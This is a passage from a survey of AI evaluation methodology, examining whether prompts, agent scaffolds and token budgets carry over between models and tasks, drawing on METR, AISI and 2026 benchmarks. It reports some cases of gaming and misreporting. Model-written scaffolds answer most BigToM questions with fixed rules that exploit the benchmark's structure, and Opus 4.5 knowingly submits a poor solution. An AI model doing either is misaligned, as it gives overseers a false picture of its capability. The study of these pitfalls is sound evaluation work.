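An evaluator can run the old prompt unchanged, borrow one from another model, revise the old one or start an optimizer from scratch. A borrowed prompt sometimes does better than one optimized directly on the model being tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6 percent of the chess puzzles with Jev's prompt and 16.3 percent on average with the best optimizer that ran on DeepSeek directly. Luck may have contributed, because the difference is about 7 puzzles and this pair stands out among many. Lesort and colleagues cite a similar finding by Agrawal and colleagues, who developed GEPA, that prompts from a small model sometimes beat prompts optimized directly on a larger one.

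The chess results don't show whether it is better to revise an old prompt or start again, because every optimizer began from the same one-sentence instruction. A clean test would run three searches on the new model with the same budget. One would start from the old prompt, one would start from a plain prompt, and one would compare prompts from other models. The test would then score the three resulting prompts on the same held-out tasks, with the unchanged old prompt as a baseline.

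Until such results exist, a cautious approach is to test the old default, a plain prompt and two or three prompts from other models on development tasks, and then revise the one that scores best. GRACE's rule of keeping a change only if it helps on separate examples is a sensible safeguard if the evaluator has enough examples to distinguish improvement from noise. The plain prompt belongs in the comparison because a correction written for an older model can hurt a newer one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for instance, solved fewer tasks when asked to reason in code than when given no extra instruction.

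The cost of searching for a better prompt depends mostly on the task. The chess experiment needed 141 optimization runs and 24 baseline evaluations, which together cost about $800, or roughly $5 per run. The same search would cost far more on an agent task that takes hours and millions of tokens, so evaluators of agents will usually be able to test only a few candidate prompts.

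## Whether scaffolds carry over to other models

Compared with a prompt, a scaffold has more parts that can suit one model and clash with another, such as its command format and its handling of memory. Developers have also tuned some scaffolds to their own models, so an evaluator who runs every model in the same general scaffold may underrate the models that have their own.

### How the scaffolds differ

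ReAct is a single loop, while Triframe has the model plan, propose several commands and rate them before each action. METR built Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview but now considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

In the GAIA experiment, Starace tested two planner-based scaffolds, which separate planning from acting. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without any tools, then the same model receives the plan in a new prompt and carries it out. The planner gets no feedback from the execution. In the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold, the model plans only the next few steps, carries them out in a second role and judges the answer in a third. If the answer isn't good enough, the rater gives a reason and the planner revises the plan.

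Codex works much like ReAct, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop at its core, though its main agent can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. People mostly use both products interactively and check the work as it goes.

The same model can work quite differently in two scaffolds. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classifies the recorded actions of coding agents with a rule-based program. Claude Opus 4.7 made about 37 percent of its edits with the built-in editing tool in a generic command-line scaffold, and about 92 percent in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 changed less, making about 69 percent of its edits through small Python scripts in the generic scaffold and about 55 percent in Codex. These figures don't show whether either way of editing solves more tasks.

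### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR runs most of its measurements in the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds, and some readers suspected that models would do much better in their developers' own scaffolds. In February 2026, METR compared the two kinds of scaffold by measuring time horizon, the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. It already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it added Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

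METR used bootstrap samples to estimate how much the comparison depended on the particular tasks in its suite. For each sample, it drew a new set of tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, and recalculated both time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which leans towards Triframe but falls well short of statistical significance.

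METR also checked whether technical faults had lowered the native scaffolds' scores. It read transcripts of tasks on which they did much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

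METR describes the software that connected the two products to its test system as rough, and thinks the agents could do moderately better with extra prompting not to give up early. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for use in Codex, might also benefit more from the Codex scaffold than GPT-5 does, though METR doubts this would more than double the time horizon.

The transcripts suggest that the native scaffolds may have had no clear advantage because METR's tasks have no human user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help to a nonexistent user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times it could query a function, it spent most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results. A human user following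 along might have caught these mistakes.

METR mentions in a footnote that Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, but this result is preliminary and METR published no figures for it. If it holds, even METR's own two scaffolds rank differently depending on the model. It would also mean that each native scaffold was compared with the METR scaffold that worked better for that model, so Claude Code might have looked stronger against Triframe.

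### Why a non-significant difference does not prove equality

The share of bootstrap samples that one scaffold wins shows the direction of a difference and how certain it is, but not its size. If an evaluator divides a model's time horizon in one scaffold by its time horizon in another, the 95 percent interval for the ratio might run from 0.95 to 1.05 in a precise experiment and from 0.4 to 2.5 in a noisy one. Each scaffold would win about half the samples in both experiments, so neither difference would be significant. But only the precise experiment would show that the scaffolds are practically equal, since the noisy one couldn't rule out that one scaffold doubles the time horizon.

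The result suggests that Codex could trail Triframe by more than it could lead. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent of bootstrap samples. If the bootstrap differences are roughly normally distributed, Codex was about one standard error behind, and the 95 percent interval runs from about three standard errors behind to one ahead.

To show that two scaffolds perform about equally well, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. A difference of 20 percent hardly affects a trend in which time horizons double every few months, but it could matter for a model close to a danger threshold. Two scaffolds with the same average score can still differ in which tasks they solve.

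METR concludes only that the native scaffolds don't make a huge difference. It had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical. But this model belongs to OpenAI's Codex line, so the result weakens the objection that GPT-5 did poorly in Codex only because it was the wrong model for that scaffold.

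### Native scaffolds on a different kind of task

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found much larger effects, in both directions. In their benchmark, an agent receives a task and must write a program that checks other agents' solutions to it. The score is the percentage of valid solutions that the program accepts plus the percentage of invalid ones that it rejects, minus 100. A program that accepts everything therefore scores 0. They ran 19 models in Pi, a general scaffold, and seven of them again in a native one:

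| Model | Native scaffold | Score in Pi | Score in native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 54.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 52.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 52.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 35.7 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini CLI | 14.2 | 5.0 |

GPT-6 Astra led Opus 4.8 by 8 points when both ran in the Pi scaffold, but Opus 4.8 led by 8 points when each model ran in its native scaffold. Gemini CLI helped the newer Gemini model and hurt the older one, so even a developer's own scaffold may not suit all its models.

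Qwen3.7 Plus also lost points with Codex (14.1), so Codex's poor results here may have more to do with how it works on this task than with a mismatch to particular models. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 6.5 points with Claude Code, so it scored about 20 points higher with Anthropic's scaffold than with OpenAI's.

On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex wrote a checker that required the raw text of a tool call to be valid JSON. Its own tests used already-parsed calls, so they never tested this requirement. The checker rejected all seven valid solutions, while the checker the same model wrote in Pi accepted all seven.

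Reasoning settings also differed between the scaffolds. In the surviving records, Opus 4.8 reasoned at high effort in Claude Code, while reasoning was off in the Pi records that mention the setting. In a separate test on GPT-6 Astra, changing from low to high effort moved the score by no more than 1.3 points, but that doesn't show how much Opus 4.8 gains from turning reasoning on.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

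Starace registered several predictions before collecting any data, then gave every model three attempts per question in each scaffold. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, without the runs that a software fault spoiled:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
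| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points on the Claude models. On two strong models from other developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, its lead was only 6 and 2 points, which could be chance. Starace concludes that the benefit depended more on the model family than on how capable the model was. Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 both gained a lot, although they are far apart in ability.

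ReAct's different tools may explain part of its deficit, but the two planner-based scaffolds used the same tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. Here too, the better scaffold depended on the model. Planner-then-executor scored 11 points higher on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 points higher on GPT-5.5, but it halved Haiku 4.5's score.

To test how well a default transfers, suppose a team had chosen a scaffold for each model in the table by taking the one with the best average on the other four. It would have picked Planner-Actor-Rater for every model except Haiku 4.5. The transfer loss would be zero for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, 4 points for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Haiku 4.5, the team would have picked planner-then-executor, the worst available scaffold for that model, and the loss would be 26 points. The average loss across the five models would be 8 points, compared with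 18 if the team had always used ReAct.

The excluded runs failed because Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own software library didn't recognise. The fault affected only the Claude models and spoiled 314 runs, mostly in the planner-based scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the Claude models' gain from Planner-Actor-Rater over ReAct falls to between 10 and 14 points, and Haiku 4.5's transfer loss falls to 20. Excluding the runs overstates the planner-based scaffolds' performance if the fault mostly struck difficult questions, but counting them as failures penalises the scaffolds for a fault in the service.

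Of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level, 15 were incomplete, all with Claude models. Starace had planned to turn reasoning on but left it off for every model to control costs. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may help less when the model already reasons at length before acting, so the gains could be smaller in normal use.

### Ten models in seven scaffolds

In a larger comparison, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 274 office and software tasks in seven scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Every model ran in every scaffold. Each task has three to seven parts with fixed weights, and a program checks the finished files. A run earns credit for each part it passes, but scores zero if it breaks a safety rule.

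For nine of the models, average scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. Six of the seven scaffolds ranked first for at least one model. Codex ranked fifth or sixth for the three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, but it ranked first for Sol and Terra on a separate set of 26 tasks with images and other media.

The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in a scaffold called Goose. One reason was that Qwen kept calling a tool named "read" or "read_file", which OpenCode has and Goose doesn't. Other models read files in Goose through the command line.

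To separate such mismatches from the general strength of a model or scaffold, Yao and colleagues calculate an interaction residual for each pair:

residual = score of the pair − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average.

The last three terms give the score that the pair would have if the effects of model and scaffold simply added up. Here is an invented example:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
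|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 52 | 48 | 50 |
| Average | 66 | 54 | 60 |

Model A averages 70 and scaffold X averages 66, against an overall average of 60, so the expected score for the pair is 76. The actual score is 80, which leaves a residual of +4. Model B with scaffold Y also has a residual of +4, even though B scores higher with X, because B loses less from using Y than A does. X is the better scaffold for both models, so making it the default causes no transfer loss despite the interaction. A loss appears only when the interaction is strong enough to change which scaffold is best.

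Residuals also depend on which models are in the table. GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose has a residual of +4.6, but this falls to +1.9 without Qwen3.8, whose very low score pulls down Goose's average.

Yao and colleagues compared using one scaffold for all ten models with choosing one for each model. They chose scaffolds on one part of the tasks and tested them on the rest, keeping tasks with the same grading template together. Choosing a scaffold for each model raised the share of held-out tasks that received full credit by 2.53 to 2.73 percentage points, and the gain was positive in all 20 repetitions. But the average score changed by no more than 0.14 points in either direction.

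Without held-out tasks, this comparison of the published scores would have been misleading. On the full set, each model's best scaffold beats OpenCode, the best shared one, by an average of 1.1 points. Nearly all of that advantage disappears on held-out tasks, so it must have been mostly luck. For full credit, the apparent advantage is 3.0 points, and most of it remains on held-out tasks. Yao and colleagues ran each task only once in each combination, so they couldn't have used the spread of repeated runs to see how much of the advantage was luck.

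Both choices used results from all ten models, so this result shows transfer to new tasks, not to new models. In a leave-one-model-out test on the published full-credit rates, choosing the scaffold with the best average on the other nine models leaves the omitted model an average of 5.9 points below its best scaffold, about twice the 3.0-point shortfall reported above. Both figures are somewhat too high because the best of seven noisy results is partly luck.

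The increase has two causes. First, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Hermes have nearly the same average full-credit rate, between 27 and 28 percent, so removing one model can change which scaffold the team chooses. Removing GLM-5.3 changes the choice from OpenCode to OpenClaw, which lowers GLM-5.3's rate by 9 points. Second, Goose has the best average on the nine models other than Qwen3.8, so a team without Qwen3.8's results would choose Goose. Qwen3.8 then gets full credit on 17.9 percent of tasks instead of 33.2 percent.

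### One default that held up on three models

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for a shared scaffold. They ran the models MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in four scaffolds on six benchmarks, with four attempts per task. They also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview on the four benchmarks that don't need images or other media.

Their main measure, Fit, counts points only from runs that end normally and produce output the scoring program can read. For each model and benchmark, it divides a scaffold's result by the best result from any of the four scaffolds, then averages these ratios across benchmarks. A Fit of 80 means the scaffold reached, on average, 80 percent of the best observed result for that model.

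OpenCode ranked first overall, with a Fit of 87 to 89 on all three models. Zhang and colleagues left out each model in turn, chose a scaffold based on the other two, and picked OpenCode every time. It was the best scaffold for the left-out model when that was MiniMax M3 or Kimi K2.7, and it trailed Codex by only 2.66 Fit points on Qwen3.6. This directly tests transfer to another model, but it covers only three models and uses the same benchmarks throughout. OpenCode falls short of 100 mainly because other scaffolds beat it on particular benchmarks, which is a problem of transfer between tasks.

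Nevertheless, the choice of scaffold could reverse the ranking of models. On 45 problems from SWE-bench, the average percentages solved were:

| Model | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 10.6 | 48.9 |

DeepSeek leads MiniMax by 6 points in Codex but trails it by 31 in OpenCode. With so few problems, the 6-point lead could easily be chance, but the 37-point change between scaffolds is too large to dismiss that way. Kimi moves from last place to second.

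OpenCode can therefore be a sensible default for all four models even though the models rank differently under Codex. The choice of default also depends on which models the team has already tested. With only the DeepSeek and Qwen results on this benchmark, the team would have chosen Codex and lost 32 points on MiniMax and 38 on Kimi.

In the worst case, changing the scaffold can eliminate most of a model's score. Kimi K2.7 scored 70 in OpenCode on ClawMark, a set of office workflows that includes images and other media, but only 12 in both Codex and Pi. Nearly all the Codex and Pi runs ended normally, so an evaluator who looked only for crashes would have missed the problem. In 40 percent of the Pi attempts, the model at some point reasoned about what to do next and then took no action, but those attempts scored barely lower than the rest, so this doesn't explain the gap. Yao and colleagues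 found a similar pattern with a later model, Kimi K3, which scored 28 in Codex and 73 in OpenClaw on their tasks with images and other media.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

A capable model might work around an awkward tool or a poor plan that would cause a weaker model to fail. If so, evaluators could worry less about scaffolds as models improve. Three studies have tested versions of this idea and reached different conclusions.

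Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across the seven scaffolds. The rank correlation was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8, where −1 would mean that every stronger model varied less than every weaker one. Starace had predicted smaller gaps for the three most capable models but rejected the prediction. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank steadily with capability among the Claude models, from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of all.

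Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested six models on HEAT-24, a set of 24 small file-handling tasks, for a total of 432 runs. The three settings were really prompts of increasing length in the same program. The light one contained little more than the task, the balanced one added a four-step process and a list of allowed files, and the strict one added six stages and explicit success criteria. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

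| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 87.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 4 e2B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 16.7 | 4.2 | 20.8 |

Cho concludes that sensitivity doesn't rise or fall steadily with capability tier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Cho places in a frontier tier, lost up to 38 points with more elaborate instructions, while the tiny Gemma model scored the same with all three prompts. All of Gemini's failures under the longer prompts were badly formatted answers, so the result reflects its ability to follow an output format more than its ability to work in a different scaffold. With one run of 24 tasks per setting, a score of 58 percent has a 95 percent interval from about 37 to 78.

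The studies differ in what they changed and in how they judged a model's strength:

| | Yao and colleagues | Starace | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Seven complete scaffolds | Three scaffolds, one with different tools | Three prompts in one program |
| Measure of strength | Average score on the same tasks | Flagship models against smaller ones | Size and how the model is hosted |
| Models | 10 | 5 | 6 |
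| Runs per task | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how model strength is measured. Gemma, for example, counts as a weak model by size but as one of the strongest by average score on the same tasks. Measuring strength by average score, as Harness-Bench does, gives a rank correlation of −0.70 for both Starace's harder questions and Cho's results.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With five models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time. The average and the spread are also calculated from the same scores, so a model that fails badly in one scaffold gets both a lower average and a larger spread. This creates a negative correlation even if ability plays no part. In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8 has the lowest average of the ten models mainly because of its low scores in Goose and Nanobot. It averages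 about 62 in the other five scaffolds, which is higher than Gemma-4-31B's score in any of the seven.

Measuring strength by each model's best score weakens the Harness-Bench correlation from −0.76 to about −0.55. This measure has the opposite bias, because a wide spread tends to raise the best score. A fairer test would measure ability on a separate benchmark. High scores can also shrink the spread, because a model that solves 95 percent of the tasks has little room to improve. This affects Cho's tasks and Starace's easier questions more than Harness-Bench, where the best model averaged 71.

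The result also depends on what counts as success. For full-credit rates in Harness-Bench, the correlation between a model's average score and its spread across scaffolds is +0.16, so stronger models no longer appear to vary less between scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but its full-credit rate varied by 9 points between scaffolds. On VerifierBench, GPT-6 Astra was the strongest of the 19 models in Pi, but it scored at least 7 points lower in OpenClaw and in mini-swe, another general scaffold.

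## Whether settings carry over to new tasks and budgets

Most comparisons so far changed the model and kept the tasks the same, but evaluators also change tasks. Suppose a team has tuned a scaffold on 100 bugs in Python projects that each take a skilled programmer about an hour to fix. The team might next use the scaffold on 50 similar bugs, on an audit of a company's payroll records, or on a bug that takes two days to fix.

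The 50 bugs are new items of a familiar kind, so most of what the team built should still help. The payroll audit is a new kind of task, and an instruction to run the project's tests is useless there. The two-day bug is a longer version of a known task, so the instructions still apply, but the model may run out of tokens, or the scaffold may drop an observation it would have kept in a shorter run. Harder tasks can also make the choice of scaffold matter more, as they did for Claude Opus 4.7 in Starace's experiment.

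When evaluators randomly hold out part of a benchmark, they test only the first of these situations, new items of a familiar kind.

### What a scaffold can encode about a benchmark

A scaffold can contain code that puts answers in the required format. If the scoring program accepts only a single letter, a few lines that extract the letter from the model's reply will keep many correct answers from being marked wrong. A scaffold can also identify the type of each question and send it to a prompt or program for that type. It can also contain a complete workflow for a job that always follows the same steps.

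In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that looks for anomalies in sensor data. An automated optimizer cut the agent's tools from more than 40 to seven, added a special tool for querying the database and told the model how the database tables are named. With these changes, the score of the small open-weight model Gemma 4 26B rose from 5.0 to 99.4 percent on held-out items.

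That scaffold would be useful to a company that runs this job every day. But the naming rule would be wrong for another database, and the agent might need a tool the optimizer removed. The 99.4 percent result therefore doesn't measure how well Gemma finds anomalies in unfamiliar systems.

### Scaffolds that strong models write for weaker ones

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to write scaffolds to help a weaker one, usually GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions from four benchmarks about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model received 195 labelled questions, wrote a scaffold, and revised it after looking at the scaffold's errors, typically over about five rounds of testing. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8 percent when it answered directly and 76.3 percent across the 57 scaffolds written for it. The best scaffold reached 91.2 percent.

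All 57 scaffolds enforced the answer format, and 54 routed questions by benchmark. Forty-five required the model to reason step by step, and 45 included special handling for questions that ask for the least likely option instead of the most likely. Thirty-one included code that solved some questions by itself. Only three took a vote among several answers.

The solver code exploited the benchmarks' structure most directly. BigToM's questions turn on whether a character noticed a change, and the text often makes this explicit, so a program can find the answer with fixed rules. In the runs that recorded where their answers came from, code or rules produced about 94 percent of the BigToM answers. This table compares that share with the effect of scaffolds from five builders, each of which also wrote scaffolds for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash:

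| Benchmark | Answers from code or rules (GPT-5.4-mini) | GPT-5.4-mini, without and with scaffold | Gemini 3.5 Flash, without and with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 94% | 50 → 89 | 49 → 92 |
| Hi-ToM | 51% | 57 → 73 | 82 → 77 |
| MMToM-QA | 44% | 41 → 70 | 75 → 84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 36% | 47 → 71 | 98 → 96 |

In one run, which scored 87.9 percent, code or rules produced nearly every answer, so the score measures the builder's program and almost nothing about GPT-5.4-mini. Qian and colleagues argue that finding regularities that code or rules can exploit is a legitimate skill of the builder. That is reasonable if the builder is the model under test, but answering this way is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what the weaker model can do.

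Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM. On the two benchmarks where it already scored above 80 percent, the scaffolds lowered its average. The builders wrote these scaffolds for Gemini, so the losses don't come from reusing a scaffold made for another model.

The builders never saw most of the test questions, and their scaffolds scored only about 2 points lower on the full set of 3,900 than on the 195 they had worked with. The full set seems to include those 195, but the overlap would raise the score by only about 0.1 points. The small drop is good evidence that the scaffolds transfer to new questions. However, all the questions came from the same four benchmarks, so the study doesn't test transfer to a new kind of task. A simple test would let the builder see three of the benchmarks and score its scaffold on the fourth, for which the scaffold would have no route or solver.

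The comparison didn't equalise budgets either. The baseline was one direct call with a plain prompt, while a scaffold could make the model reason at length or call it several times. Extra computation can't explain the answers that came from code, but it may explain part of the rest.

### How varied tasks limit a single scaffold

Yang and colleagues tested their optimizer on seven business tasks, including budget approvals, website management and code refactoring. For each task and each of three small models, the optimizer used 20 percent of the items to find failures and propose changes, and another 20 percent to choose among the resulting scaffolds. The final score came from the remaining 60 percent, which the optimizer had not used. The chosen scaffolds significantly improved scores for 16 of the 21 combinations of task and model. Gemma's average rose from 31.4 to 80.2 percent, compared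 with 89.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in a generic scaffold.

The study measured how varied a task was by recording the sequence of tool calls that a large model made on each item and calculating how much these sequences differed. More varied tasks tended to have lower final scores with an optimized scaffold (rank correlation −0.96 across the seven tasks). The study then compared versions of two tasks with different numbers of workflows. For example, a budget task might ask only for total costs, or also for decisions about emergency funds. The average score with an optimized scaffold fell from 89.1 percent in the least varied version to 68.0 percent in the most varied.

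Both results concern the final score rather than the gain over a generic scaffold. Varied tasks may be harder, which would lower the score even if the scaffold helped just as much. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a fixed plan can't fit items that require different plans. The test also covered only one task at a time, so it doesn't show how well a scaffold for budget approvals would work for refactoring.

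The difference in cost varied by task. On budget approvals, Gemma improved from 75.0 to 98.3 percent while its cost per item fell from 3.9 to 1.7 cents, so extra spending can't explain the gain. On refactoring, it improved from 32.2 to 65.0 percent but cost about three times as much. Three attempts in the generic scaffold, at about the same total cost, would have been a useful comparison for refactoring.

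### Scaffolds assembled for each task

If no single scaffold suits every task, a program could assemble one for each. Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Task-Specific Agent Harnesses at Test Time with Reusable Primitives*, calculate how much this could gain in a simple case. Suppose a mechanism helps on a share μ of tasks, by u points on average, and hurts on the others by c points. Leaving it on everywhere loses (1 − μ) × c compared with using it only where it helps, and leaving it off everywhere loses μ × u. The better fixed choice therefore loses

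min(μ × u, (1 − μ) × c).

If a mechanism raises scores by 20 points on 30 percent of tasks and lowers them by 5 on the rest, it should stay on, because averaged over all tasks the gain is 6 points and the loss is 3.5. A perfect selector would turn the mechanism on only for the tasks it helps, and so avoid the loss. This calculation assumes that the effects of different mechanisms add up. A real selector also makes mistakes, so it may do worse than the best fixed choice.

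Kuang and colleagues built a system called STITCH on this idea. A development agent studied failed runs and wrote a library of mechanisms. One, for example, saves copies of important files and restores them if the model damages the originals. Before each new task, the model reads descriptions of the mechanisms and selects any that suit the task, and a fixed program adds them to a simple starting scaffold. The model selected none for about half of the tasks.

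They tested STITCH with GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 45 from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks in a command-line environment. None of these tasks had played a part in the development. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with two attempts per task:

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 73.0 | 60.0 |
| Codex | 79.0 | 56.7 |
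| Best single mechanism, always on | 76.0 | 66.7 |
| Mechanisms chosen at random | 73.3 | 63.5 |
| STITCH | 80.5 | 72.2 |

STITCH's claimed gain of up to 12 points is over the starting scaffold on Terminal-Bench, where it succeeded in 11 more of 90 attempts. Using one fixed mechanism for every task gives more than half of that gain. Choosing a mechanism for each task adds 5.5 points, or five attempts, although luck slightly inflates the fixed mechanism's score because it is the best of five on the same tasks. On SWE-bench, STITCH leads Codex by three attempts out of 200, too few to establish a difference. With GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex did better than STITCH, at 88.0 percent against 86.5.

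The study also tested transfer between the two benchmarks. STITCH beat the starting scaffold on Terminal-Bench by 11.1 points using only the mechanisms developed on SWE-bench. This is better evidence of transfer to a new kind of task than the other two studies offer. But the researchers used development tasks from Terminal-Bench to revise the descriptions of when each mechanism applies, and both benchmarks consist of technical work on a computer's command line, so the move between them is smaller than a move to, for example, a payroll audit.

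Selecting the mechanisms cost 3 to 4 percent as much as one attempt at the task. That figure excludes the cost of using them, and some of them rerun checks or repeat measurements. Kuang and colleagues report no comparison at equal token budgets, so some of the gain could come from longer runs.

### The budget as part of the configuration

Like a prompt, a token limit can become outdated. If last year's models stopped making progress after 1 million tokens, a limit of 2 million was ample. If a newer model is still making progress at 2 million, the same limit will cut it off and the evaluator will record a failure.

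A curve of the score against the budget shows this most clearly. The evaluator gives every run a high limit, say 50 million tokens, and records how many tokens each successful run had used when it succeeded. The score at 10 million is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. One set of runs thus gives the score at any budget up to the limit, but not above it. The scores at lower budgets may be wrong if the model is told its limit and would have worked differently with a smaller one.

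In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported such curves for hacking tasks, based on tests that AISI and the security company Irregular each ran on their own tasks. Larger budgets had rarely changed results for earlier models, which tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual limits. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved at least once by 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

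AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, expressed the effect as time horizons at an 80 percent success rate, rather than the 50 percent METR uses. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same increase raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A time horizon that doubles every five months under the smaller budget would double about every three months under the larger one.

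AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million limit for some measurements, because a constant limit keeps results comparable and because without it models solve too many of the tasks for a time horizon to be calculated. The 14-hour estimate is probably much less certain than the 2-hour one, since it depends on how models would do on tasks longer than any in the suite.

Longer tasks also need larger budgets. AISI compared the human working time for 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. Token use grew roughly as working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. By that rule, an eight-hour task needs about four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task, though individual tasks vary widely. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about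 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that models were still getting further as their budgets approached 100 million tokens.

### What a plateau does and does not show

If the score is still rising at the token limit, it underestimates what the model could do with more tokens. If the score has leveled off, more tokens probably won't help much in that configuration, but the model may not have reached the limit of its ability.

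*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind many of AISI's curves, lists other possible causes. The evaluator may have limited the number of actions or the running time, the scaffold may handle a long record badly, or the model may have had no opportunity to revise its answer. In the paper's experiments, the scaffold summarised older material when the record became too long, and models could submit up to 999 answers. A run ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

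On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help little when a model can't check its work. But the models had no tools on this test, so the plateau doesn't show how well they could do if allowed to look up medical guidelines.

Feedback can also make a curve rise. In the hacking tests, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct and let the model continue if it wasn't. That is fair for hacking, but an ordinary user asking an academic question has no such perfect check. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also ran their five non-hacking benchmarks without this feedback.

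More computation doesn't always help. METR saw almost no change when it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a larger budget in Claude Code. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a hierarchy, reports a similar result for GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex, where higher reasoning effort changed the average by −1.0 points (95 percent interval −3.0 to +0.7). But the higher setting used only 12 percent more tokens, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a tenfold increase. Combining three runs tripled the cost and changed the average by at most half a point.

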